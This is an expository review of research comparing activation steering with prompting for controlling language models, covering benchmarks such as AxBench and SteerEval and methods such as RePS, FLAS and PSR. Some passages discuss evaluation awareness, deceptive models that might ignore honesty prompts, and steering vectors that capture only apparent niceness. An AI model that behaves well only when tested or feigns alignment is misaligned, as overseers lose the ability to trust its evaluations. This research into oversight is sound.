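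The author began from an analogy with people, in which weak steering resembles an intrusive thought that most people dislike but don't act on, and strong steering resembles an obsession or delusion that controls behaviour but makes the person less capable. Golden Gate Claude fits the second description, since it brought up the bridge whether or not it was appropriate, rather than cleverly guiding conversations towards it. Commenters weren't convinced. One saw no reason why steering should resemble a mental disorder, and attributed resistance to self-repair, in which a network compensates when one of its parts is disturbed. Another pointed out that chemical signals in the brain work much like steering vectors. Someone replied that the brain produces those signals itself and has learned with them, whereas a model hasn't learned to work with a vector from outside. This difference also helps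 to explain prompting's advantage, because developers have trained models to follow prompts.

The author was particularly worried about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Tests are worthless if a model behaves well only during them, so researchers have used steering to make models treat a test as real use. If steering stops working, they lose this safeguard. A prompt is not an obvious replacement, since a model that suspects a test can also doubt a prompt saying it isn't being tested.

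The author based "soon" on a comparison with evaluation awareness. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked that one of its tests looked unrealistic. By September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised so many tests that it complicated the work of Apollo, an outside evaluator. The author argued that if evaluation awareness could become a serious problem in a year and a half, resistance to steering might develop as quickly. The comparison shows that such changes can be fast, but it doesn't establish how fast this one will be. The post also cites recovery from steering in Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that this model recovered at a rate of only 3.8%, against less than 1% for smaller models. The trend was in the predicted direction, but resistance was still far from making steering useless.

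The main objection in the comments was that steering methods can improve too. One commenter compared the author's method to "14th-century surgery". Larger models may arrange their activations in more complicated shapes, so that adding a straight vector produces activations the model wouldn't normally have. A better method could follow those shapes. On this view, the author had to show why steering methods couldn't become more sophisticated as models do. Another commenter recommended editing more layers and asking more varied questions. That commenter was also developing a method that works through the model's weights, and had seen no clear limit in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

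The author accepted much of this. The post was meant to "point out the smoke", and the author had already written in it that more elaborate methods, such as removing sparse autoencoder features, might last longer. The author also thought that false facts might be unusually hard to steer towards, and admitted to perhaps not being very good at steering. But the author still found it worrying that the larger Gemma models were harder to steer than the smaller ones.

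The author's best reply was that, if the objection is right, safety would depend on researchers finding a better steering method for each new generation of models, and on developers making the effort to use it. That is worse than having a method that keeps working. By contrast, better models tend to follow prompts better, at least for ordinary requests. So even if the forecast is wrong that steering will fail altogether, it could still be right that steering will take more work while prompting takes less.

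### Steering and prompting as relatives or partners

Most steering vectors are computed from activations that prompts produced, so steering moves a model towards the state a different prompt would have put it in. This made one LessWrong commenter pessimistic about steering. If a model takes "please be nice" to mean "please look nice to a human", a niceness vector computed from such prompts might represent looking nice, and the steered model could still betray the user when nobody would notice. The commenter knew of no evidence against this and expected that a method without the problem would be extremely hard to find.

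The argument applies most clearly to vectors computed from pairs of prompts. Researchers find sparse autoencoder features without such pairs, and some defenders of steering hope that these features match the model's own concepts better than instructions do. But someone still has to decide which feature represents niceness, usually by looking at the texts where it is active, and real and pretended niceness can look the same there. If the commenter is right, steering may work for adjusting tone but add little protection against deceptive models, the use for which its advocates most want it to succeed.

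The more optimistic version is that the two methods will be combined. The advocate behind the "best practice" forecast expected the gains from steering to add to those from prompting and fine-tuning. This is mechanically plausible, since a vector can shift activations that a prompt has already shifted. An operator could also use the methods for different purposes, describing the task in the prompt and reserving steering for the few behaviours that users must not be able to change. A prompt can explain a complicated task, but later text can override it, whereas a vector added at every token stays in place whatever a user writes.

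Combining steering with a prompt is only worthwhile if it works better than the prompt alone. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared the methods on two Llama models and found that adding a prompt improved on steering alone, but that prompting alone was about the best method overall.

### The forecast that prompt engineering would fade

Some people who expected text to remain the main way of controlling models still thought that prompt engineering had no future. They argued that as models got better at understanding plain requests, nobody would need special skill to write prompts. In *The Snowmobile Symptom*, Chris von Csefalvay (2025) called himself a public sceptic who had considered prompt engineering a stopgap. Looking back over a year and a half in July 2025, he judged that he was "mostly proven right", because there were no millions of highly paid prompt engineers and smarter models needed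 much less prompt engineering. Goedecke's remark about "you are an expert" is a small example of the same trend, since better models have made that once-useful phrase unnecessary.

Von Csefalvay was judging his own forecast, and the number of people with a job title is a weak measure of whether a skill matters. People were also renaming the skill. In June 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, said that he preferred the term "context engineering", meaning giving the model all the context it needs to plausibly solve the task. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed. He wrote that people associate prompts with short everyday requests, whereas serious applications have to fill the context window "with just the right information for the next step". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) predicted on 27 June that the term "may have sticking power", and it has lasted reasonably well. In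 September 2025 Anthropic published a guide to context engineering, describing the practice as "the natural progression of prompt engineering".

Von Csefalvay thought the new buzzword was "more confession than innovation". That seems fair, since using it amounts to admitting that clever wording was never the most important part. The forecast was largely right about wording, but wrong if it meant that preparing a model's input would stop requiring skill. Someone still has to choose which documents, earlier messages and worked examples the model sees. According to a passage on Willison's blog two days later, large context windows are no excuse for carelessness, because every token in the context influences the model, "for better or worse".

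The change makes prompting a stronger competitor to steering. A slider for tone or length would have been most useful when users had to find the right phrasing by trial and error, but plain requests now achieve much of what it would offer. Supplying information, such as the contents of a codebase or the history of a customer's complaint, remains difficult. A single fixed vector is poorly suited to carrying such detail, as Goedecke argued about codebases.

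### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions, which researchers can investigate separately.

| Point | Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Does a well-made vector change behaviour more than a well-written prompt? | Wu and Goedecke expect prompts to be enough for most purposes |
| Imitability | Can steering reproduce what a prompt does inside the model, and can prompts reproduce the effects of steering? | If each can copy the other, the choice is mostly about convenience |
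| Reliability | Does the method work across different inputs and under attack, without making the output worse? | Steering can become routine only if its side effects are small |
| Reach | Can steering change things that prompts can't, and does this last as models grow? | Turner's hopes and the narrowing-range forecast conflict here |
| Cost | How much computing, data and effort does each method take? | Savings matter only if they outweigh the work of making and checking a vector |
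| Access | Who is able to edit a model's activations? | Most users of commercial models can send only text |

These questions matter more to some views than to others. Steering could be weaker than prompting in nearly every ordinary task and still be worth having if it can change behaviour that prompts can't. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives the example of a deceptive model, which might ignore an instruction to be honest but might not be able to ignore a change to its activations. If steering did work on such a model, the pessimistic view of steering as a relative of prompting would be wrong, since it predicts that a deceptive model would defeat both. Prompting could still be the right default, because the argument for it is about what most operators need most of the time.

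Access could determine which method people use, even if steering worked well in every other respect. A company that runs its own model can add a steering vector without telling anyone, but its customers can only control the model through text. More capable open models would let many more people try steering, which is why Goedecke thought he might change his mind in 2026.

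## Which gives stronger control in direct comparisons

At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tested whether steering could make Gemini 1.5, a commercial model, answer questions more truthfully, and they published the results in January 2025. Experiments on smaller models had suggested that a steering vector could add to the gains from fine-tuning and worked examples. If the same had held for Gemini, steering could have become a useful part of its safety training.

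They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, in a multiple-choice form with one correct answer per question. Their training method, BiDPO, uses gradient descent to adjust a vector so that adding it makes the correct answer more likely relative to an incorrect one, and subtracting it does the opposite. They trained the vector on 256 questions. For comparison, they put the same questions and answers into the prompt as worked examples (multi-shot prompting) and, separately, trained a LoRA on them.

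On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google later updated, the steering vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 for multi-shot prompting and 17.8 for LoRA. A single training step on one question raised accuracy by more than 10 points. An internal client at Google strongly preferred steered models to models with a system prompt.

| Method | Accuracy, first version | Accuracy, updated version |
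|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 worked examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Trained steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

The vector did slightly better than before, but the worked examples now added 20 points instead of 4. Steering fell behind because prompting had improved, as we would expect from Wu's argument about instruction-following. Adding the vector to a LoRA also no longer helped, training on a single question no longer gave a reliable gain, and steering made free-form answers slightly worse. After trying a new vector made for the updated model, the client now strongly preferred the system prompt.

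Turner and Kurzeja therefore called the result "largely negative", even though the vector added 17.6 points. An operator could gain more points by pasting examples into the prompt. The vector's remaining advantage on this task was that it took up no context space, unlike 256 worked examples.

Their postmortem also found problems with the early successes. The vector had seemed to help on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, but only because someone had reversed the labels. After reading through TruthfulQA, they concluded that its multiple-choice version was low quality and that the vector might only have learned simple patterns in the answers. Their validation set was so small that only gains of about 10 points were statistically meaningful. They also wished they had tested longer answers sooner. Most importantly, they discovered that the first version of Gemini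 1.5 had been poor at learning from examples in its prompt, so steering had beaten a weak competitor. They thought they could have saved a lot of time by noticing this earlier.

Turner credited Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who had been sceptical and had predicted the outcome more strongly than Turner had. In a comment under the post, Turner wrote that it was painful to admit he had lost a bet. He still expected steering to have targeted uses, especially with vectors that switch on only under certain conditions.

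### How AxBench scores control

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the same month as the Gemini trial and covers hundreds of behaviours, whereas the trial mostly concerned one. It compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters).

The test starts from a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or "phrases indicating time indicators or duration". The concepts are short descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma models, which a language model wrote from text where each feature is active. There are 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers to assorted instructions and works the concept into each one. Another 72 examples contain the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions. The steering methods learn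 from these 144 examples, although some use only the 72 that include the concept.

Wu and colleagues tested each concept on ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday user requests unrelated to the concept. For example, the model might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge while explaining how to care for a wooden table. For steering, they tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and measured its score on the other five.

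A language model then judges each answer. It gives 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that only partly includes the concept but is otherwise perfect gets (1, 2, 2), for an overall score of 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. An answer that fully includes the concept and is relevant to the instruction, but is unreadable, gets (2, 2, 0). Its overall score is 0, because the harmonic mean is zero when any part is zero. Ordinary averages would be 1.67 and 1.33, which are too close to show how useless the second answer is.

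This scoring penalizes steering heavily because an answer can get 0 if the coefficient is too low or too high. The benchmark averages over all answers, so a method that gives perfect answers half the time and fails completely otherwise can't score above 1.

The prompting method is simple. A language model writes a prompt for each concept, and the prompt goes in front of the instruction. It has no strength to adjust, so it gets one attempt per instruction. These are the average scores:

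| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (representation fine-tuning) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
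| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

(A prompt doesn't act at a particular layer. Its scores differ between columns because each layer has its own list of concepts.)

Prompting scored more than three times as high as difference in means on the larger model, and sparse autoencoders scored even lower. Among the steering vectors, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closest to prompting. It trains one direction per concept both to detect the concept in a text and to make the model produce it. On the smaller model it scored 0.633 at layer 10, not far below prompting, but on the larger one prompting scored well above it.

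Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits activations rather than weights. If it counts as steering, steering had already matched prompting on the 2B model in January 2025. Difference-in-means vectors and sparse autoencoder features, which draw the most attention, did badly.

A vector can be good at detecting a concept but bad at producing it. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, slightly better than asking a language model. When Wu and colleagues selected autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept, steering scores fell a little. They also attributed some of the autoencoders' poor performance to shallow feature descriptions. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) counters in its subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Its steering tests use the best of 20 strengths for each feature, whereas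 the prompt again has no setting to adjust.

### Training better vectors

Four months after AxBench, Wu and another group of colleagues reported a better way of training a vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, called it RePS, for reference-free preference steering. Most earlier training on AxBench had simply made the answers containing the concept more likely. RePS trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, a plain answer y and an answer yᶜ that includes the concept. With the vector added, it increases

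Δ = (β / length of yᶜ) × log p(yᶜ) − (1 / length of y) × log p(y)

Dividing by length stops long answers from counting for more. The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when yᶜ is much less likely than y under the original model, so unlikely answers get a stronger push. The other half of the objective removes the vector's direction from the activations and trains the model to prefer the plain answer. The vector is therefore trained both to introduce the concept when added and to suppress it when the vector's direction is removed. The coefficient also varies at random during training, which makes training more stable.

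RePS is "reference-free", which means that, unlike the earlier method BiPO, it doesn't constrain the steered model to stay close to the original. Wu and colleagues argue that this constraint is a mistake when the goal is unusual behaviour, since the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

| Model and layer | Prompting | RePS vector | Same vector, earlier objective | BiPO vector |
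|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.663 | 0.199 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.568 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.217 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.580 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.219 | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.228 | – |

A single RePS vector beat prompting at one layer of the smallest model. Prompting won on every larger model, where RePS reached 82% or 83% of prompting's score at the best layers. The two Gemma-3 models used a different set of 100 concepts and much longer answers, so their higher scores don't by themselves show that larger models are easier to control. RePS improved on the earlier objective on every model, but only slightly on the Gemma-3 models, where a thorough search over training settings had helped both objectives. Prompting was also better at suppressing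 concepts, except when users tried to override the prompt.

BiPO, which Turner and Kurzeja used on Gemini under the name BiDPO, scored only about 0.2 here, yet it nearly equalled LoRA on TruthfulQA. A method can succeed at choosing the better of two plausible answers and still fail at working an unrelated topic into an answer.

RePS still needs a new training run for each concept, while much of the convenience of prompting is that it needs none. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that difference by training a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. HyperSteer slightly beat prompting on concepts from its training set but did worse on new ones, scoring 0.608 against 0.762 for prompting on the 2B model and 0.934 against 1.091 on the 9B model.

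### The claim to have beaten prompting

A year later, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, claimed the first learned method that consistently outperforms prompting on AxBench. They call it FLAS, for flow-based activation steering. Instead of adding one fixed vector, FLAS moves each activation in several small steps and works out a new direction before each one:

next h = h + (T/N) × v(h, t, c)

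Here c is the concept's description in words, t is the distance already covered, N is the number of steps (normally three), and T sets the overall strength. A small network computes v, taking into account the current activation and the tokens before it, so different tokens can move in different directions. If v were always the same vector, the steps would add up to ordinary steering with a coefficient of T.

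Jin and colleagues trained this network on about 16,000 AxBench concepts and left the language model frozen. An operator can then steer toward a new concept by describing it in a phrase, as in a prompt, without further training. They also used the same steering strength for every concept, whereas most earlier steering scores relied on choosing a strength for each one.

| Method | 2B, concepts seen in training | 2B, new concepts | 9B, concepts seen in training | 9B, new concepts |
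|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

Using several steps improves FLAS's score considerably, but even with a single step it scored 0.837 on new concepts with the 2B model, which is above prompting. FLAS was behind prompting when trained on about 1,900 concepts and overtook it somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

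FLAS's lead over prompting on the 2B model is far too large to be chance. On the 9B model, its lead for new concepts is only 0.022, which is too small for this comparison to establish. Jin and colleagues copied the prompting scores from Sun and colleagues, who had not released their list of new concepts, so FLAS was tested on a different sample of 100. On the 2B model, the choice of 100 concepts alone could shift the FLAS score by almost 0.04. FLAS also wrote answers of up to 256 tokens, double the original AxBench limit, which gave it more room to bring in the concept. The word "consistently" is therefore based on one clear win and one near tie. Jin and colleagues also tested FLAS on a third model, Qwen3-4B, where it scored 0.960, but they compared this with the prompting score for Gemma-2-2B and gave no prompting score for Qwen.

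Scores copied from earlier papers can be badly out of date. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original AxBench experiments. A simple learned shift in the activations reached 0.867. If better tuning can raise LoRA's score that much, the prompting score from early 2025 might also have room to improve.

GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples. For "numerical references or identifiers", the prompt told the model to weave such references into its answers "even if they seem tangential or unrelated to the main question." This is a reasonable prompt, but nobody revised it after seeing how the Gemma model responded, as a person would if the model ignored it. FLAS, by contrast, had trained on thousands of concepts from the same source as the test, with example answers by GPT-4o-mini,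 which also judged the results.

Like FLAS, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports beating prompting on both Gemma-2 models, though with a noticeable drop in relevance on the smaller one. Its method imitates the effect of a prompt inside the model.

### Broad traits and exact wording

AxBench mixes broad concepts with very narrow ones, so its averages can hide a difference between them. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that separates them. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of detail, with eight concepts per level and 72 in all. At the first level, the goal might be to express autonomy. At the second, the model has to express it through choices people make for themselves, and at the third, it has to use the term "self-authored".

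A language model again scores concept, instruction and fluency, this time from 0 to 4, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. Xu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Averaging their results for Gemma-2-9B over the three areas gives the following scores. (The averages in the paper's own text are a little lower for steering.)

| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
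|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Prompting scored near 3 throughout. Steering matched prompting for general aims, did somewhat worse on manner of expression, and did much worse on exact wording. Difference in means, which had performed very poorly on AxBench, was as good as a prompt when the goal was to sound enthusiastic or independent. On the other two models, steering roughly matched a plain prompt for general aims, but a prompt with three examples was clearly better than both.

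The failure on exact wording makes sense because a fixed vector suits a tone that should run through the whole answer, while a phrase such as "self-authored" has to appear at a suitable point, spelled correctly, without being repeated afterward. Raising the coefficient doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues found that the concept score often stayed low at this level even when steering was strong enough to damage the rest of the answer. RePS did better than difference in means, so training can close part of the gap, but RePS still did much worse than a plain instruction to use the term.

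*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found a similar pattern for single vectors. With enough searching over settings, steering matched or exceeded prompting on low-granularity concepts but stayed meaningfully below it on high-granularity ones. The paper averaged the scores of five prompts rather than using the best one, which made prompting easier to beat.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps explain the AxBench results, because concepts taken from sparse autoencoders are often narrow. Wu and colleagues, who built AxBench, had already noted that its concept descriptions tend to concern particular tokens and miss higher-level ideas. AxBench therefore probably understates how well simple vectors work for tasks such as making a model more polite.

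But a much smaller experiment suggests that steering doesn't always have the advantage on broad traits. This was the comparison on two Llama models mentioned earlier in connection with combining the methods, and it used a software kit from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The kit's Auto Steer tool takes a request such as "be funny", generates contrasting examples, and automatically chooses sparse autoencoder features and strengths. The researcher tried ten such requests on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with 30 questions for each. The competing prompt was just the request, added to the end of the question.

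This minimal prompt changed behaviour at least as much as Auto Steer for most traits and left the answers coherent. Auto Steer alone reduced coherence by about 0.6 on a five-point scale. One model, steered to be more creative, began a story about a magical forest with "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas". Combining the prompt with Auto Steer changed behaviour the most, but the answers still lost coherence. On the larger model, letting another language model pick three features from a list worked better than the automatic tool, so poor choice of features was part of the problem. These results come from a week's work in January 2025 on a tool that has since changed, and the researcher presented the numbers only as a rough indication.

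### Mentioning a concept and doing a job

Jin and colleagues publish sample answers that show what a high AxBench score can look like. In one example, a Java user has found a bug and asks when to compare strings with == and when with .equals(). The answer is supposed to include the concept of guidance and tips for communication. The prompted model gives a normal technical explanation without any communication advice, so its overall score is 0. The FLAS answer compares == to "navigating a maze with poorly marked paths" and recommends articulating one's thoughts clearly. It scores 1.2 overall, with full marks for following the instruction.

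In another example, the concept is numerical references and the user asks why stars are hard to see in a city. The FLAS answer includes plenty of numbers, but it suggests that rural areas "might exhibit 75 stars", when thousands are visible under a dark sky. The judge again gives full marks for following the instruction. AxBench doesn't check whether an answer is true, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) observes that AxBench's tests for unwanted effects cover only instruction following and fluency.

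Nearly every operator would prefer the prompted answers in both cases. The benchmark measures whether a method can force a topic into a text where it doesn't belong, and training a model to be helpful tends to make this harder. This is a legitimate test of strength that could matter to an operator who has to override a model's habits, and it shows that vectors and learned flows can be strong. But a higher score doesn't mean that customers would get better answers. A support team's goal of a friendlier tone is closer to the general aims in SteerEval, where simple vectors and prompts did about equally well. If the team also wants every reply to contain a particular legal notice, a prompt is much better because the wording has to be exact.

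These benchmarks are also a limited guide to current products because they used small models. Prompting scored about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B and about 1.1 on Gemma-2-9B, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. FLAS's lead on new concepts shrank from 0.253 on the smaller model to 0.022 on the larger one. Jin and colleagues did not test anything larger, and current commercial models follow instructions far better than Gemma-2-9B. Of these comparisons, only the Gemini trial used a commercial model, and a single update put prompting ahead in that trial.

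## Whether steering can copy what a prompt does inside the model

A prompt changes the activations of the tokens that come after it, so researchers can measure that change and try to reproduce it without the prompt. Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs do this in *Steer Like the LLM*. They take a question and a second version of it that includes an instruction, for example to flatter the user. The model answers the second version. They then run the model over that same answer twice, once after each version of the question, and subtract:

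edit for token i = activation with the instruction − activation without it

Adding these edits to the plain run at some layer would turn it into the prompted run at that layer, so a prompt is a special case of an activation edit, as Turner and colleagues also argue. The edit for each token depends on the instruction, the question and everything the model has written so far.

A single steering vector could replace these edits exactly if they all had the same direction and length. Heyman and Vandeputte consider a shared direction plausible for some instructions, given the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. A shared length is implausible because, when they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the edits at layer 16 were strong on some tokens and almost absent on others. The strong edits tended to occur at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic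 or not. Other traits and models showed similar variation.

This helps to explain why a single steering vector can work less well than a one-sentence prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt makes an edit of length 5 at ten tokens of a hundred-token answer and leaves the other ninety alone. A constant vector of length 0.5 adds up to the same total, but it is ten times too weak at the ten tokens that matter. A vector of length 5 is right for those ten tokens, but it also makes an equally large edit at the other ninety, which can easily make the text incoherent.

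### A separate coefficient for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte call their method *prompt steering replacement* (PSR). It keeps one direction v but computes the strength for each token from that token's own activation:

h′ = h + α × λ(h) × v

λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets the vector v, the weights w and the number b. If w · h + b is 2.5 at the start of a sentence, PSR adds 2.5αv there. If it is −0.7 in the middle of a phrase, λ is zero and PSR leaves the activation unchanged. The operator can strengthen or weaken the whole effect by changing α.

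To train PSR on a trait, the researchers collect the model's prompted answers and discard those that a judge finds incoherent or lacking the trait. They then adjust v, w and b to reduce the squared difference between the steered and prompted activations in the edited layer and all later layers. A larger version edits every layer, with a separate v, w and b for each. An alternative objective trains PSR only to make the prompted answers more likely, without matching activations. Because PSR learns only from cases where the prompt worked, it could in principle outperform the prompt it imitates.

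The first test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The table gives the average trait score out of 100, with each method's coefficient set so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. All the trained methods in the table learned to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
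| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR applied in all layers beat the prompt on all three models, though only narrowly on the two Llama models. Varying the strength by token helped a lot when only one layer was edited. It made little difference when every layer was edited, and on the smallest model the fixed-strength vectors did better. So using the same strength for every token is only part of the reason simple vectors do badly. Training the vector and spreading it over the layers matter at least as much.

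Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a fixed vector's effect to the appropriate tokens. They checked this by measuring the distance between the steered and prompted activations, divided by the distance the prompt itself moved the activations. A value of 1 means that steering came no closer to the prompt than doing nothing. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the single-layer methods were above 1 at the layer they edited and fell below 1 in later layers. PSR in all layers did far better and provides the most direct evidence that steering can copy a prompt. From layer 10 onward, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than were the activations produced by a different wording of the same instruction.

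The second benchmark, IFEval, uses instructions that a script can check, such as answering without commas or in a given format. For this benchmark, PSR was trained to reproduce the prompted answers. The table shows how often each method followed the instructions.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method based on difference in means | 29.0% | 39.1% | 19.8% | 30.8% |
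| PSR, all layers | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Prompt | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |

PSR did about as well as the prompt on two models, slightly worse on Phi-3-mini and much worse on Gemma-2-9B. Five of the twelve instruction types include a detail such as the number of sections, and an edit trained for "several sections" can't be given the number. Without those five types, PSR scored higher than the prompt on three models but still lower on Gemma-2-9B (78.1% against 85.4%). For several instruction types, training barely reduced the difference between the steered and prompted activations, apparently because one direction per layer was too little to express what the prompt did.

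On AxBench, PSR applied to all layers scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting on Gemma-2-2B, and 1.120 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. On the smaller model, PSR had a higher concept score than the prompt (1.06 against 0.72) but a lower score for relevance to the question (1.43 against 1.76). PSR scored higher overall on that model because it expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, so it did not faithfully copy the prompt's effect.

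### How much of a prompt's effect a simple edit recovers

PSR assumes that the edit has one direction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, instead asked what kind of mathematical operation turns the activations under one prompt into those under another. They gave six models, three of which also process images, the same texts or images under pairs of prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" At each layer, they recorded the activation of the last input token and fitted five maps, each a generalization of the one before, from the first prompt's activations to the second's.

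| Map | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Translation | Adds the same vector to every activation |
| Rigid map with uniform scaling | Rotates or reflects the whole set, and enlarges or shrinks it |
| Axis-wise scaling | Stretches each axis by its own factor |
| Affine | Mixes the coordinates in any linear way |
| Non-linear | Applies a small neural network |

Ordinary steering with a fixed vector is a translation. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the maps on some of the texts or images and scored them on the rest:

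share recovered = 1 − (squared error after the map ÷ squared difference between the two prompts' activations)

Translation accounted for the largest share, especially in early layers. The affine step added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and the non-linear network each added little. The shares vary by layer, model and type of prompt, and the paper gives no overall percentage. For example, OPT-2.7B, an older language model, depended less on translation in its early layers than Llama 3 and Qwen3 did.

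A translation can recover most of the change a prompt makes and still miss an important part of it, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged. Suppose the first number in an activation represents a story's topic and the second its emotion. A sad story about work has the activation (3, −0.5) and a happy one (3, 0.5). Adding the vector (0, 2) to both gives (3, 1.5) and (3, 2.5), which are as far apart as before. Multiplying the second number by 4 would instead give (3, −2) and (3, 2), making the stories much easier to tell apart by emotion. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that real prompts rearrange activations in this way, so that texts with the same emotion form tighter groups when the prompt asks about emotion.

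They also tested how the maps affect behaviour by running a model under the first prompt, replacing the last input token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and letting the model continue. Translation alone moved the answers substantially toward the second prompt's task, and the more flexible maps moved them closer. The affine map was the least flexible map to come near the second prompt's grouping of the texts, and the non-linear map improved on it only modestly. The more flexible maps can also be much larger. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a full affine map has a matrix of about 17 million entries, while translation uses a vector of 4,096.

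The prompts were short instructions, and the edits were made to one token at one layer. The results therefore support the idea that simple edits can capture a brief instruction, but they don't cover worked examples or long system prompts.

### Steering only at the start

Zhu and Zhu give a reason to expect that longer prompts are harder to copy. An added prompt token contributes one more term to an attention head's weighted average of values. They prove that steering can exactly match a prompt inside one head by editing an existing token to supply both its own term and the prompt token's. This works if the edited token's attention weight equals the sum of the two tokens' weights and its value equals the weighted average of their values. For example, if the existing token has weight 2 and value 1, and the prompt token has weight 1 and value 4, the edited token needs weight 3 and value (2 ×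 1 + 1 × 4) / 3 = 2. Such an edit is possible as long as some change to the activation alters how much attention the token receives without altering its value.

But those weights hold for only one query. The next token has a different query and would divide its attention differently between the original token and the prompt token, while the edited token stays the same. Zhu and Zhu prove that the match holds for a limited set of queries, and that outside this set the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Each extra prompt or steered token can shrink this set. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the errors tended to grow as they added tokens. The proof covers one attention head with the other activations held fixed, so it doesn't establish that a whole steered model can match a prompted one.

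A prompt appears only once but affects the whole answer, so Zhu and Zhu tried *prefix steering*, which adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector at the final prompt token and continues for at most a handful of tokens. In one example, they applied the vector at a single token after a request for drug-synthesis instructions, and the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

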